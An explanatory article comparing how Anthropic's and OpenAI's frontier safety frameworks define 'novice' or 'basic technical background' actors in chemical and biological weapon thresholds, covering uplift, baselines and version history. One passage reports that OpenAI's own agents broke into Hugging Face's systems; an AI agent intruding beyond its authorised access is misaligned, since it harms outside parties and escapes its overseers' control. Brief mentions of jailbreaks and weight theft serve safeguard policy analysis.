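# Novices and people with basic technical backgrounds in frontier AI capability thresholds

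## What a capability threshold is and why it names an actor

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that a developer sets in advance and at which it promises, or at least plans, stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold for models that could help people with modest training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes these people as having "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them "novice" actors and defines the term as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Both thresholds cover known threats, meaning weapons or agents that already exist or that someone has made before. Each company has a separate threshold for novel ones.

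Both documents are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") models says which abilities would worry it and what it will do once a model has them. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models. The companies come closest to agreeing on biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes an emerging consensus among its member firms on one core threshold. The frameworks began as voluntary documents but have since served as a foundation for laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

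### From threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk, and a model at Critical creates a route to severe harm with no ready precedent. The definition of High for biology and chemistry mentions novices. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before any outside release and security controls during development. At Critical, it also requires the safeguards during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet determined what would be sufficient at Critical, so its rule is to halt further development until it has.

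People make the decision based on tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees both. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical level and required stronger safeguards.

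The novice wording quoted here comes from version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Anthropic has loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards over time. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and uses a table that lists each capability, what Anthropic plans to do about it, and what it recommends to the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it first activated in May 2025. These include automated filters (classifiers), exemptions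 from those filters for trusted users, an ongoing search for "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to bypass its restrictions), and security controls. The company also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

### The five parts of a misuse threshold

A misuse threshold concerns what a person could do with a model, rather than what the model might do by itself. Its wording can have up to five parts, and the table shows the parts of the two current wordings. Anthropic calls its threshold in the table CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2.

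| Part | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Novice" actors |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Compared with what | No baseline in the wording | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| To do what | Create or obtain, and deploy, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Create known biological or chemical threats |
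| With what scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Severe harm: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

The second part, the amount of help, goes by the name of uplift: how much more a person can do with the model than without it. In a trial with people, researchers can compute it as a difference between two success rates:

uplift = (success rate with baseline tools and the model) − (success rate with baseline tools alone)

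Success rates with and without the model can be meaningfully compared only if they are for the same kind of person and the same task. OpenAI's word "counterfactual" implies this comparison, since advice that a person could have found just as easily with a search engine adds nothing. Neither company specifies how large the difference must be. If a model raises a group's success rate from 2% to 4%, the rate has doubled but risen by only two percentage points, and whether that is "significant" or "meaningful" help is a matter of judgement.

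The baseline is whatever tools the person has without the model. OpenAI fixes it at 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If the baseline instead moved with the market, a developer would compare each new model with last year's models, and small gains could add up to a large one that no single comparison showed. Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons, but a footnote defines the baseline for novel weapons as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

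The two thresholds also differ slightly in what the person does with the help. Anthropic's wording covers creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it, while OpenAI's covers only creating one. A model that helped only with making a weapon could therefore in principle reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Neither wording covers nuclear or radiological weapons, the other two categories in the common abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI explains why it leaves them out in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The company says that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and that advice cannot remove the physical barrier of getting fissile material and specialised equipment.

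The amount of harm required is the part of the threshold that varies most. OpenAI's companion document repeats the novice wording almost word for word, but it counts as a systemic risk any material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This bar is far lower than the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework, presumably because the document has to satisfy laws with their own definitions. Anthropic gives no figure for known weapons and explains "catastrophic" only in general terms, as the most severe harms that advanced AI might bring, with existential threats as one example.

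### Why the actor matters

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model explains the basics of a harmless laboratory task very well but has nothing to add at the level of current research. Of 100 engineering graduates, 5 complete the task without the model and 30 with it. Of 100 working microbiologists, 90 complete it without the model and 91 with it. The uplift is 25 points for the graduates and 1 point for the microbiologists. The model has therefore reached a threshold of 10 points of uplift for people with a basic technical background, but it is far below a threshold of 10 points for experts. The result depends on which actor the threshold names, because the model, the task, the baseline of no model access and the harm are the same in both cases.

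OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the companion document, which sorts models into tiers. Tier 1, the lowest, covers models that give minor uplift or lower barriers for experts, and can include even those that give step-by-step guidance. Tier 2 covers models that give novices meaningful help towards a known threat.

For known threats, a capability threshold depends heavily on the actor it names. People have already made these weapons, so the threshold needs to identify when a model lets a different sort of person make them. One of OpenAI's five criteria for choosing which risks to track is that a risk be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools and without frontier AI. The description may include the scale, the cost and the threat actor, so an attack that a trained specialist could have carried out in 2021 can still be net new if the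 attacker is a novice. Why the companies set their first misuse threshold at the novice tier rather than the expert tier is a separate question.

The choice of actor also determines how strong an attacker the safeguards must withstand. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither the product nor stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would make individual users or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument includes precautions against opportunistic theft. For novel weapons, the actor is a "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The safeguards then have to withstand well-staffed attackers, with security roughly at SL4, the fourth level on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

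Not every threshold names an actor. The second half of OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that, once connected to equipment, could do the whole job without human intervention, so there is no human actor to specify. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity also mentions no attacker, only the removal of bottlenecks to large-scale operations, but the companion document ties nearly the same wording to uplift for "small organizations". A company can evidently write a threshold either way, but if it names an actor, it must find out what such people can do.

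### Tests that stand in for people

The direct way to find out would be to give novices a model and watch them work. For biology and much of chemistry, that requires a wet lab, where people handle living or chemical material rather than work on a computer. The setting matters because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, such as a cook's ability to tell from the feel of a dough that it needs more water. If laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a model could reproduce everything in the textbooks and still leave a beginner unable to complete an experiment. But a model that can diagnose what went wrong from the beginner's description may replace some of the missing skill. OpenAI evidently has this possibility in mind, since its examples for Tier 2 include answers that resemble a direct conversation with a specialist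 and make for successful troubleshooting.

Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers rely mostly on proxy tests. A proxy test is a written or automated test of the model, and its score stands in for a trial with people. OpenAI runs a set of these tests before deployment and decides in advance which scores would suggest a new tier. A poor score can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a good score does not establish that it has, because the test measures what the model knows and not what a novice could do with it. OpenAI also gives priority to biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category, including chemistry.

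*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even uplift trials with people measure only a proxy for what CB-1 and CB-2 are about, because the volunteers may differ from the most likely attackers and have different facilities. That seems right, but a trial is a closer proxy than a written test because it includes people of roughly the kind described in the threshold.

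When it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, the company has to decide how to classify it. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT with access to a computer terminal, as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. A model's official level can reflect a company's caution as much as any finding about novices.

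### A novice in what?

In a capability threshold, the word "novice" only makes sense relative to a field. A programmer with twenty years of experience is an expert in software but may well be a novice in biology, with no more idea of how to keep a cell culture alive than a first-year student has. That programmer would get little from a model's help with routine code and perhaps a great deal from its help in a laboratory. Likewise, a microbiologist may need to start almost from the beginning in synthetic chemistry.

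A person can therefore be intelligent, well educated and well paid and still be a novice in the sense that matters here. Readers can learn little from a study's results for "novices" unless they know what the participants had studied and which of the skills in the task they already had.

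## Anthropic's phrase: "basic technical backgrounds"

Anthropic began describing attackers by their training in October 2024, when it added the phrase "basic technical backgrounds" to the threshold in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The latest known version, 3.4, still contains the same phrase, but the threshold now covers fewer kinds of weapon and includes a condition on the scale of the damage. Anthropic has also dropped an appendix that explained how to apply the threshold.

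### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) placed a model at ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, compared with what people could already get from sources such as search engines and textbooks. The increase could come from spreading existing abilities to more people, lower costs or new methods of attack. This definition mentions no level of training. Anthropic named a kind of attacker instead, because it expected the risk to rise first from "non-state attackers", among whom it counted hackers, terrorist groups and industrial spies. It said it would consider states, and about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, at higher levels. Anthropic's (2023) announcement, published the same day, gave use by "terrorists or state actors" as an example of misuse.

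Affiliation is a poor guide to skill. One terrorist group may have a trained chemist while another has nobody with laboratory experience, and the same model could be useless to the first and very valuable to the second. In its rules for testing safeguards, Anthropic considered experiments that would divide people "with similar levels of expertise to real threat actors" into groups with and without the model. Running such an experiment requires deciding what that level of expertise is.

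A year later, Anthropic decided on a threshold. The main table of version 2.0 sets it at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons of any kind. The table gives "undergraduate STEM degrees" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) as an example of such a background. Anthropic's stated reason was that this capability could greatly increase the number of actors able to do this sort of damage.

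According to an appendix to version 2.0, Anthropic would judge a model by comparing what potential attackers could achieve with full access to it against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, "but no initial specialized expertise". Anthropic conceded in the footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It therefore kept a list of capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, which it treated as sensitive but planned to share with organisations such as government AI safety institutes.

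Anthropic kept the wording in version 2.1 but labelled the threshold CBRN-3, because it had added a higher one, CBRN-4, which concerned state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. The working definition of CBRN-4 was a model that could raise a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Version 2.2 followed in May 2025 with the same two thresholds.

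In version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic kept the description of the person but changed that of the weapon. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons and limited the threshold to chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It also removed the CBRN labels and the detailed appendix. The short names CB-1 and CB-2, which Anthropic uses elsewhere, do not appear in the policy. Anthropic's published change notes for versions 3.1 to 3.4 do not mention the threshold for known weapons, and its wording is the same in version 3.4 as in version 3.0.

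| Version | Who, at the lower threshold | Which weapons | Who, at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Non-state attackers | Any means of catastrophic misuse, starting with tests for bioweapons | Not yet defined |
| 2.0, October 2024 | People with basic technical backgrounds | All CBRN weapons | Not yet defined |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams |
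| 3.0, February 2026 | Unchanged | Chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damages | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist |

### Who decides what the words mean

Anthropic has left the terms of its thresholds loose, partly on purpose. In version 3.4, it says it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, makes judgement calls on interpretation. Version 2.2 had a fuller rule for unintended ambiguities, under which Anthropic would follow the judgement of that officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next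 update.

Under the older versions, vague terms pushed Anthropic toward caution. It had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The vagueness of "significantly" made that case harder to make. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic anticipates a substantial period in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but the risk still cannot be ruled out. Version 3.4 has no such automatic rule. Instead, Anthropic commits to discussing whether it believes its models have crossed a threshold in Risk Reports published every three to six months. For known weapons, the answer currently makes little difference, because Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections either way.

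### The current sentence, term by term

The sentence in version 3.4 refers to AI systems with the "ability" to help, so a model can reach the threshold even if it refuses every dangerous request. Anthropic was explicit about this in version 1.0, where it wrote that ASL-3 describes a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not safety features stop it from answering. Under version 2.2, Anthropic tested models without their safety training because it assumed that users might jailbreak a model or that somebody might steal its weights.

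Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" does not specify how to measure help or how much of it is significant. A model might raise a person's chance of success, shorten the work or make it cheaper. The same row of the table recommends that users should not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which suggests that Anthropic means the chance of success. On that reading, a model that saved a graduate three months of a year's work would not count, unless the time saved kept the graduate from giving up. It would count on a looser reading that included saving time. The confidential list of capabilities may once have clarified some of this for people inside the company, but outsiders cannot check a model against a list they have not seen.

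The phrase "individuals or groups" covers one person or a group of any size. Size matters because people can divide the work. Thirty engineering graduates could each learn one part of a project that none of them could complete alone, so they might need less help from a model. Anthropic probably has small groups in mind, since its recommendation refers to "individual users and relatively small teams". In the change notes to version 2.2, Anthropic explained that the scenarios behind this threshold involve large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak that works on any request than through theft.

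The current sentence sets no limit on money or time. In the 2024 appendix, the hypothetical attackers had funding and at most a year. Giving volunteers a month or three years could produce opposite test results for the same model, and both tests would fit the wording of version 3.4. Anthropic may well still use the old assumptions, but the policy no longer includes them for known weapons.

The phrase "basic technical backgrounds" leaves open both a person's field and their present skill. "Technical" is broader than "biological" or "chemical", so a degree in civil engineering fits the example as well as one in biochemistry, although the biochemist has spent many hours in teaching laboratories and the engineer probably has not. In the 2024 appendix, Anthropic used the phrase "basic STEM backgrounds" and added that the attackers start without specialised expertise. That helps a little, but a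 biochemistry degree is arguably some specialised expertise already. "Background" also describes a person's past rather than their present skill. Somebody who took a chemistry degree in 1995 and has sold insurance ever since still has the background, but may have forgotten most of the chemistry.

The **"e.g."** makes the degree an example, not a requirement. A laboratory technician with a vocational certificate or a self-taught programmer can have a basic technical background without having gone to university. If Anthropic had written "i.e.", the degree would have been the definition, and anyone recruiting volunteers for a trial could have checked their transcripts. Instead, recruiters have to judge whether a person is sufficiently like a STEM graduate, and the policy doesn't specify whether to compare years of study, mathematics or time in a laboratory.

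The slash in "create/obtain and deploy" means that creating and obtaining a weapon are alternatives, so a model could count because it helps a user acquire one, even if the user never does any laboratory work. The "and" makes deployment part of the test too.

The 2024 appendix used "or" where the main table used "and". It referred to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, so help with production alone would have been enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic presented the table as a summary and the appendix as the full version, which suggests that the "or" applied. The 2026 rewrite removed the appendix and left only the "and", which on paper makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic may not have intended that, because the row's heading still refers only to weapons "production".

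The "and" also leaves one case unclear. Suppose a graduate could deploy the weapon unaided but could not produce it, and a model then made production possible. The model has reached the threshold if the test is whether the graduate can now complete both stages, but not if the model must help with both. An evaluator who tests the stages separately would need to know which reading applies, because a low score on deployment rules a model out only under the second.

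The condition **"serious potential for catastrophic damages"**, new in 2026, applies to the weapon and not to the particular attack. A weapon that could cause a catastrophe counts even if the attack would probably fail, but one that could at worst kill a handful of people does not. In version 1.0, Anthropic had in mind events on the scale of "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", the same order of harm that OpenAI uses for High. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives no such figures, but lists existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic harm.

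A few graduates with a known chemical weapon seem unlikely to destabilise global systems. Either the bar is so high that almost no chemical weapon would meet it, or Anthropic means something less extreme when it applies "catastrophic" to known weapons. The less extreme meaning seems more likely, because Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain sense. But that sense could cover anything from an attack that kills a few thousand people to a pandemic.

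### The distance to CB-2

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons during 2026 but kept the phrase "basic technical backgrounds". In version 3.0, the novel weapons threshold required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the actor. Anthropic revised this text in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern". In version 3.4, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse, and the actor is a "well-resourced team". The model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that the team can complete the whole project without recruiting a world-leading specialist. A footnote suggests that there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists.

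Anthropic had realistic threat actors in mind when it chose its example of such a team, the programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. The person in CB-1 may have only a bachelor's degree, possibly in an unrelated subject, and may work alone. The PhDs have each spent several more years in research and have acquired much of the tacit knowledge that an engineering graduate lacks.

The two groups need different things from a model. The CB-2 team can pay for equipment and already has trained scientists, so the model needs to supply only what money cannot easily buy, which is expertise at the very top of a narrow field. The graduate has little beyond general scientific literacy, so the model has to cover many topics and patiently teach things that an ordinary biologist already knows. Most general-purpose models will probably reach CB-1 first, since routine knowledge is much more common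 in textbooks than the expertise of a few hundred people. But a specialised scientific model could in principle greatly help the PhDs and be almost no use to the graduate, who would not know what to ask it or what to do with the answer.

The two descriptions also leave a wide gap between them. A biologist with a new PhD but no money or team fits neither, having far more than a basic technical background and far fewer resources than a programme with millions of dollars.

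## OpenAI's phrase: "novice" actors

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a level for the lone PhD biologist who falls between Anthropic's two thresholds. Its CBRN category had four levels of risk. Significant help for experts in making known weapons counted as Medium, and help for people with basic training counted as High. In April 2025, OpenAI cut the four levels to two, and the lower one now concerns "novice" actors.

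### The order of actors in 2023

As the levels rose, the person getting help needed less training. A model at Low was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, so OpenAI named no actor. At Medium, the model increased the ability of "existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields" to create a known threat. At High, it enabled "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" (OpenAI's example was an "introductory undergraduate biology course") to create a threat. At Critical, it enabled anyone to create a known threat. OpenAI probably left out "known" at High by accident, since it used the word at Medium and Critical.

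For experts, the level also depended on how dangerous the threat was. A model that could help an expert with a novel threat was High, and one that could help with a "highly dangerous" novel threat was Critical. OpenAI compared a highly dangerous novel threat to a new agent in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) category for agents that kill many of their victims and spread easily. A model was also Critical if it could make a weapon by itself once somebody had connected it to equipment.

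OpenAI would deploy only models that scored Medium or lower once mitigations were in place. A model that helped experts make known weapons could therefore be deployed with no extra safeguards. This happened in 2024 with o1-preview, which OpenAI rated Medium because it helped experts with planning. GPT-4o, released a few months earlier, had been rated Low.

OpenAI intended to test both experts and beginners. The Beta includes a mock scorecard, with placeholders for the results, in which biologists with PhDs and undergraduates with some biology coursework do the same written task using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT. OpenAI also ran a real study with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 student-level participants who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI used one such course as its example of basic training at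 the High level.

### From four levels to two

OpenAI called its 2023 levels "speculative" and expected research to change them. OpenAI (2025) announced in a February update on its voluntary commitments that it would release refined risk thresholds, and version 2 of the framework followed on 15 April. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. That seems fair, since moving from Low to Medium had not required any new safeguard.

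But OpenAI also changed what counted as High and Critical. The table shows how each version classifies the same six abilities.

| What the model makes possible | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts get significant help with a known threat | Medium | No level |
| People with basic training create a known threat | High | High |
| Anyone at all creates a known threat | Critical | High, with no separate level |
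| An expert develops a novel but weak threat | High | No level |
| An expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| The model completes the work without a human | Critical, for any CBRN threat | Critical, for biological threats only |

The third row covers a model that could help a complete beginner make a known weapon. In 2023, such a model would have been Critical, and OpenAI could have continued developing it only with mitigations that lowered the risk to High. It now counts as High, because people with a basic background could presumably use it at least as well as complete beginners. The rule on halting development therefore no longer applies to it.

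The fourth row matters because OpenAI called weak novel threats a "leading indicator" of catastrophic new ones in the Beta, and Version 2 has no equivalent warning level. Vaccines and other defences may not exist against catastrophic new threats. A general-purpose model that helped experts with weak novel threats would probably also help novices with known ones, and so reach High anyway, but a specialised research tool might not.

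In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warned against relying on OpenAI's change log for version 2 because it is incomplete. The log's entry on the levels does not explain why OpenAI dropped the level for helping experts with known threats, or the separate level for complete beginners.

The rule on releases changed less than it might seem. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, but the old limit applied to a model's score after mitigations. Under the Beta, OpenAI could also have released a High model if safeguards had lowered its score to Medium, and it suggested restricting access to trusted parties as one way to do that. In version 2, the level describes what the model can do, regardless of safeguards.

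### The High threshold, term by term

OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful", although in the Beta it suggested that a model at Medium for cybersecurity might make skilled operators more than twice as fast at key tasks.

The verb "enables" arguably matters more than "meaningful". If a model takes novices through nine-tenths of a project but none of them can finish it, the model has significantly helped them but has not enabled them to create anything. Significant help might be enough under Anthropic's wording. The fixed 2021 baseline is also new in version 2. In the Beta, OpenAI compared models with "existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines.

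OpenAI's novice has some training, whereas the everyday word can also cover people with none, which may be why the company puts it in quotation marks. The definition also doesn't specify any level of skill with AI. When OpenAI tests a model, it uses the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses, to approximate the most an attacker could get out of it. A person new to both biology and chatbots would probably get less.

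In the 2023 Beta, a model at High enabled "anyone with basic training" to create a threat. Read literally, this means that even the least able person with that training could succeed. In version 2, "anyone" appears only in the definition of a novice, and the threshold refers to "novice" actors in general, which could mean every novice, most of them or a talented few. A model that enabled 1 novice in 20 to succeed would be far below the threshold if it refers to every novice, but above it if it refers to a talented few.

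OpenAI's description of the risk favours a loose reading. The company worries about a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks by non-state actors using known threats. Even a small success rate could produce such an increase if enough people tried.

"Relevant" limits the background to fields that bear on the task. Geology is a technical subject, but it would do little to prepare someone to work with bacteria, so a geology graduate fits Anthropic's example more easily than OpenAI's definition. OpenAI does not say how close the field must be, so it's unclear whether a chemist has a relevant background for a biological threat or only for a chemical one.

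The amount of training a novice has is also less clear than it was in 2023. OpenAI removed the example of an introductory biology course, and a "background" sounds like more than one course. If OpenAI now has better-trained people in mind, the High threshold is easier for a model to reach, because they need less help from it.

The threshold only requires the novice to "create" the threat, but OpenAI considers use elsewhere in the framework. It describes the whole category as one that can reduce barriers to "creating and using" such weapons, and its tests cover five stages from the first idea to release. A model's score may therefore partly reflect knowledge that the threshold does not require.

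### Experts, machines and the other categories

The Critical threshold for biology and chemistry doesn't mention novices. A model reaches the threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can create a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The wording sets no baseline and doesn't require the help to be "meaningful" or "counterfactual". OpenAI doesn't define "expert" there, although it defines "novice" in the row above.

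Critical is the more serious level, even though it concerns the more skilled person, because of the threat involved. OpenAI says this threat could kill millions of people, with few safeguards available to society. A model that enabled a novice to develop such a threat would presumably also be Critical, since an expert could make at least as much use of the same help.

Novices are also absent from the framework's other categories. For cybersecurity, both thresholds in version 2 depend on what the model can automate. At Critical, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In its rationale for the Beta's cybersecurity levels, OpenAI wrote that the abilities at High would be "usable by actors of many skill levels", but it did not include this in the definition. The High threshold for AI self-improvement refers to an OpenAI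 researcher, who gets the equivalent of a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI does not explain this difference. A likely reason is that a cyberattack takes place on computers, so a capable model can do most of the work itself. Making a biological weapon involves physical work, which a person has to do until a model can control the equipment. How much help that person needs depends on what they can already do.

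### "Minimal expertise" and other descriptions

OpenAI uses less formal language when it writes for the public. Its June 2025 blog post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warned that models could help "people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats" or assist highly skilled actors. "Recreate" is a plain word for making a known threat. "Minimal expertise" suggests less training than "a basic relevant technical background" does, but a footnote to the post has "novice actors with basic relevant training", which is closer to the Beta's wording and suggests that OpenAI sees little difference between training and background.

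The choice of actor also affects what the public can get from a model. In the post, OpenAI said it would train its models to give high-level insights that support experts' understanding, while leaving out enough detail to prevent "novice misuse". Because an experienced virologist, unlike a novice, can fill in missing details from memory, the policy does less to stop a virologist with bad intentions.

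The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's companion document, repeats the novice wording in its Tier 2. It also uses the term "non-specialist" for a person who would struggle to find the same information on the open internet or in manuals. One of its Tier 1 examples is information that needs "expert interpretation to be actionable". This comes close to a practical test of whether an answer helps a novice, namely whether a non-specialist can act on it without asking an expert what it means.

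The boundary is less clear for experts. Tier 1 covers only "minor uplift" or lower barriers for them, so a model that gave experts major uplift towards a known threat would fall in Tier 1 only if "lowers barriers" includes large reductions. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the companion document does not replace the 2025 threshold.

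### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment and to better reflect what future models can do. It gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), published the same day, called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. The wording about novices dates from April 2025.

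OpenAI made the change for cybersecurity reasons. Its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. The August announcement doesn't mention novices or biological weapons.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it does not seem to have done so. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, it linked to its April 2025 announcement of version 2. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described version 2's thresholds.

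OpenAI also kept using the old levels for biology. It rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, as High in biological and chemical risk on 30 October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's new safety practices, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and safety reviews before a model moves from one stage of development to the next.

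"Novice" remains in the framework only because OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version by the start of December 2026.

OpenAI has also proposed a very different kind of threshold for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive levels of general capability. One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Such a threshold would not specify an attacker or measure how much a model improves a person's ability to make a weapon, so it could not easily replace the one for novices.

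## Who the two phrases include and leave out

The table shows how "basic technical backgrounds" and "a basic relevant technical background" differ by applying both phrases to eight invented people, who have no training beyond what is described. "In" means the phrase describes the person, "out" means it does not, and "unclear" means a careful reader could decide either way. These verdicts are inferences from the wording, not rulings by either company.

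| Person | Anthropic: "basic technical backgrounds" | OpenAI: "basic relevant technical background" |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year biology student with one laboratory course | Unclear | In |
| Computer science graduate who has never worked in a wet lab | In | Out (too little training) |
| Mechanical engineer | In | Unclear |
| Hospital laboratory technician without a degree | In | In |
| Self-taught hobbyist | Unclear | Unclear |
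| Pharmacist | In | In |
| Microbiology master's graduate with two years of laboratory work | Unclear | Unclear |
| Virologist with a PhD | Out (too much training) | Out (too much training) |

Both phrases seem meant to exclude experts, although read literally they could include even the virologist, who has a basic background and much more. If "basic" only set a minimum, a model that helped only senior virologists could count as helping novices, and OpenAI would have had little reason to refer separately to "an expert" at the Critical level. Anthropic's other documents also support the narrower reading. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) refers to the people in question as "non-experts". In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic warns that a capable enough model could "raise novices to the level of experts", which makes sense only if experts are outside the tier.

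The two phrases give different results for the student, the computer scientist and the engineer. The computer scientist matches Anthropic's example exactly, because computer science is a STEM subject, but most computer science degrees include no biology or chemistry that OpenAI would count as "relevant". A graduate who had specialised in analysing genetic data would be harder to classify. The engineer has probably taken some chemistry and is used to physical equipment, which may be relevant enough for a chemical threat but not for a biological one.

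The student's laboratory course in biology is clearly relevant, but it may not be enough training. In 2023, OpenAI used an introductory biology course as its example of basic training. Anthropic's example is a finished degree, and the student is only about halfway to one. Anthropic's wording therefore covers the computer scientist more clearly than the student, even though only the student has worked in a laboratory. Anthropic would probably include both, since it offers the degree only as an example.

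Both phrases include the pharmacist, but less clearly for chemistry than for biology. OpenAI has a single threshold for the two subjects, and a pharmacist may be well above a basic level in one and close to it in the other. New pharmacists in the United States hold a doctorate, but that doesn't settle the question because it is a professional qualification that involves much less research than a PhD. It is unclear whether the phrases include the hobbyist, because "self-taught" describes how a person learned, not how much. A hobbyist who has spent five years in a community laboratory may have more practical skill than most graduates, while one who has only watched videos may have none.

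OpenAI loses little by leaving out people with too little training, such as computer scientists, because a model that enabled them to create a known threat would presumably enable biology students to do so as well. Leaving out people with too much training, such as virologists, matters more, because a model could greatly help them create known threats without reaching either threshold.

Anthropic's phrase "basic technical backgrounds" is broad enough that an evaluator could test people who fit it and still miss those most likely to succeed with the model's help. For example, an evaluator might recruit only computer scientists and engineers, who all fail even with the model's help. Biochemistry graduates, who also fit the phrase, might have succeeded with the same model.

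### A degree or laboratory experience

Neither phrase mentions hands-on laboratory experience. A degree is easier to check, but it is weak evidence of laboratory skill. A hospital technician without a degree may handle samples every day, while a computer scientist with a degree may never have handled a sample.

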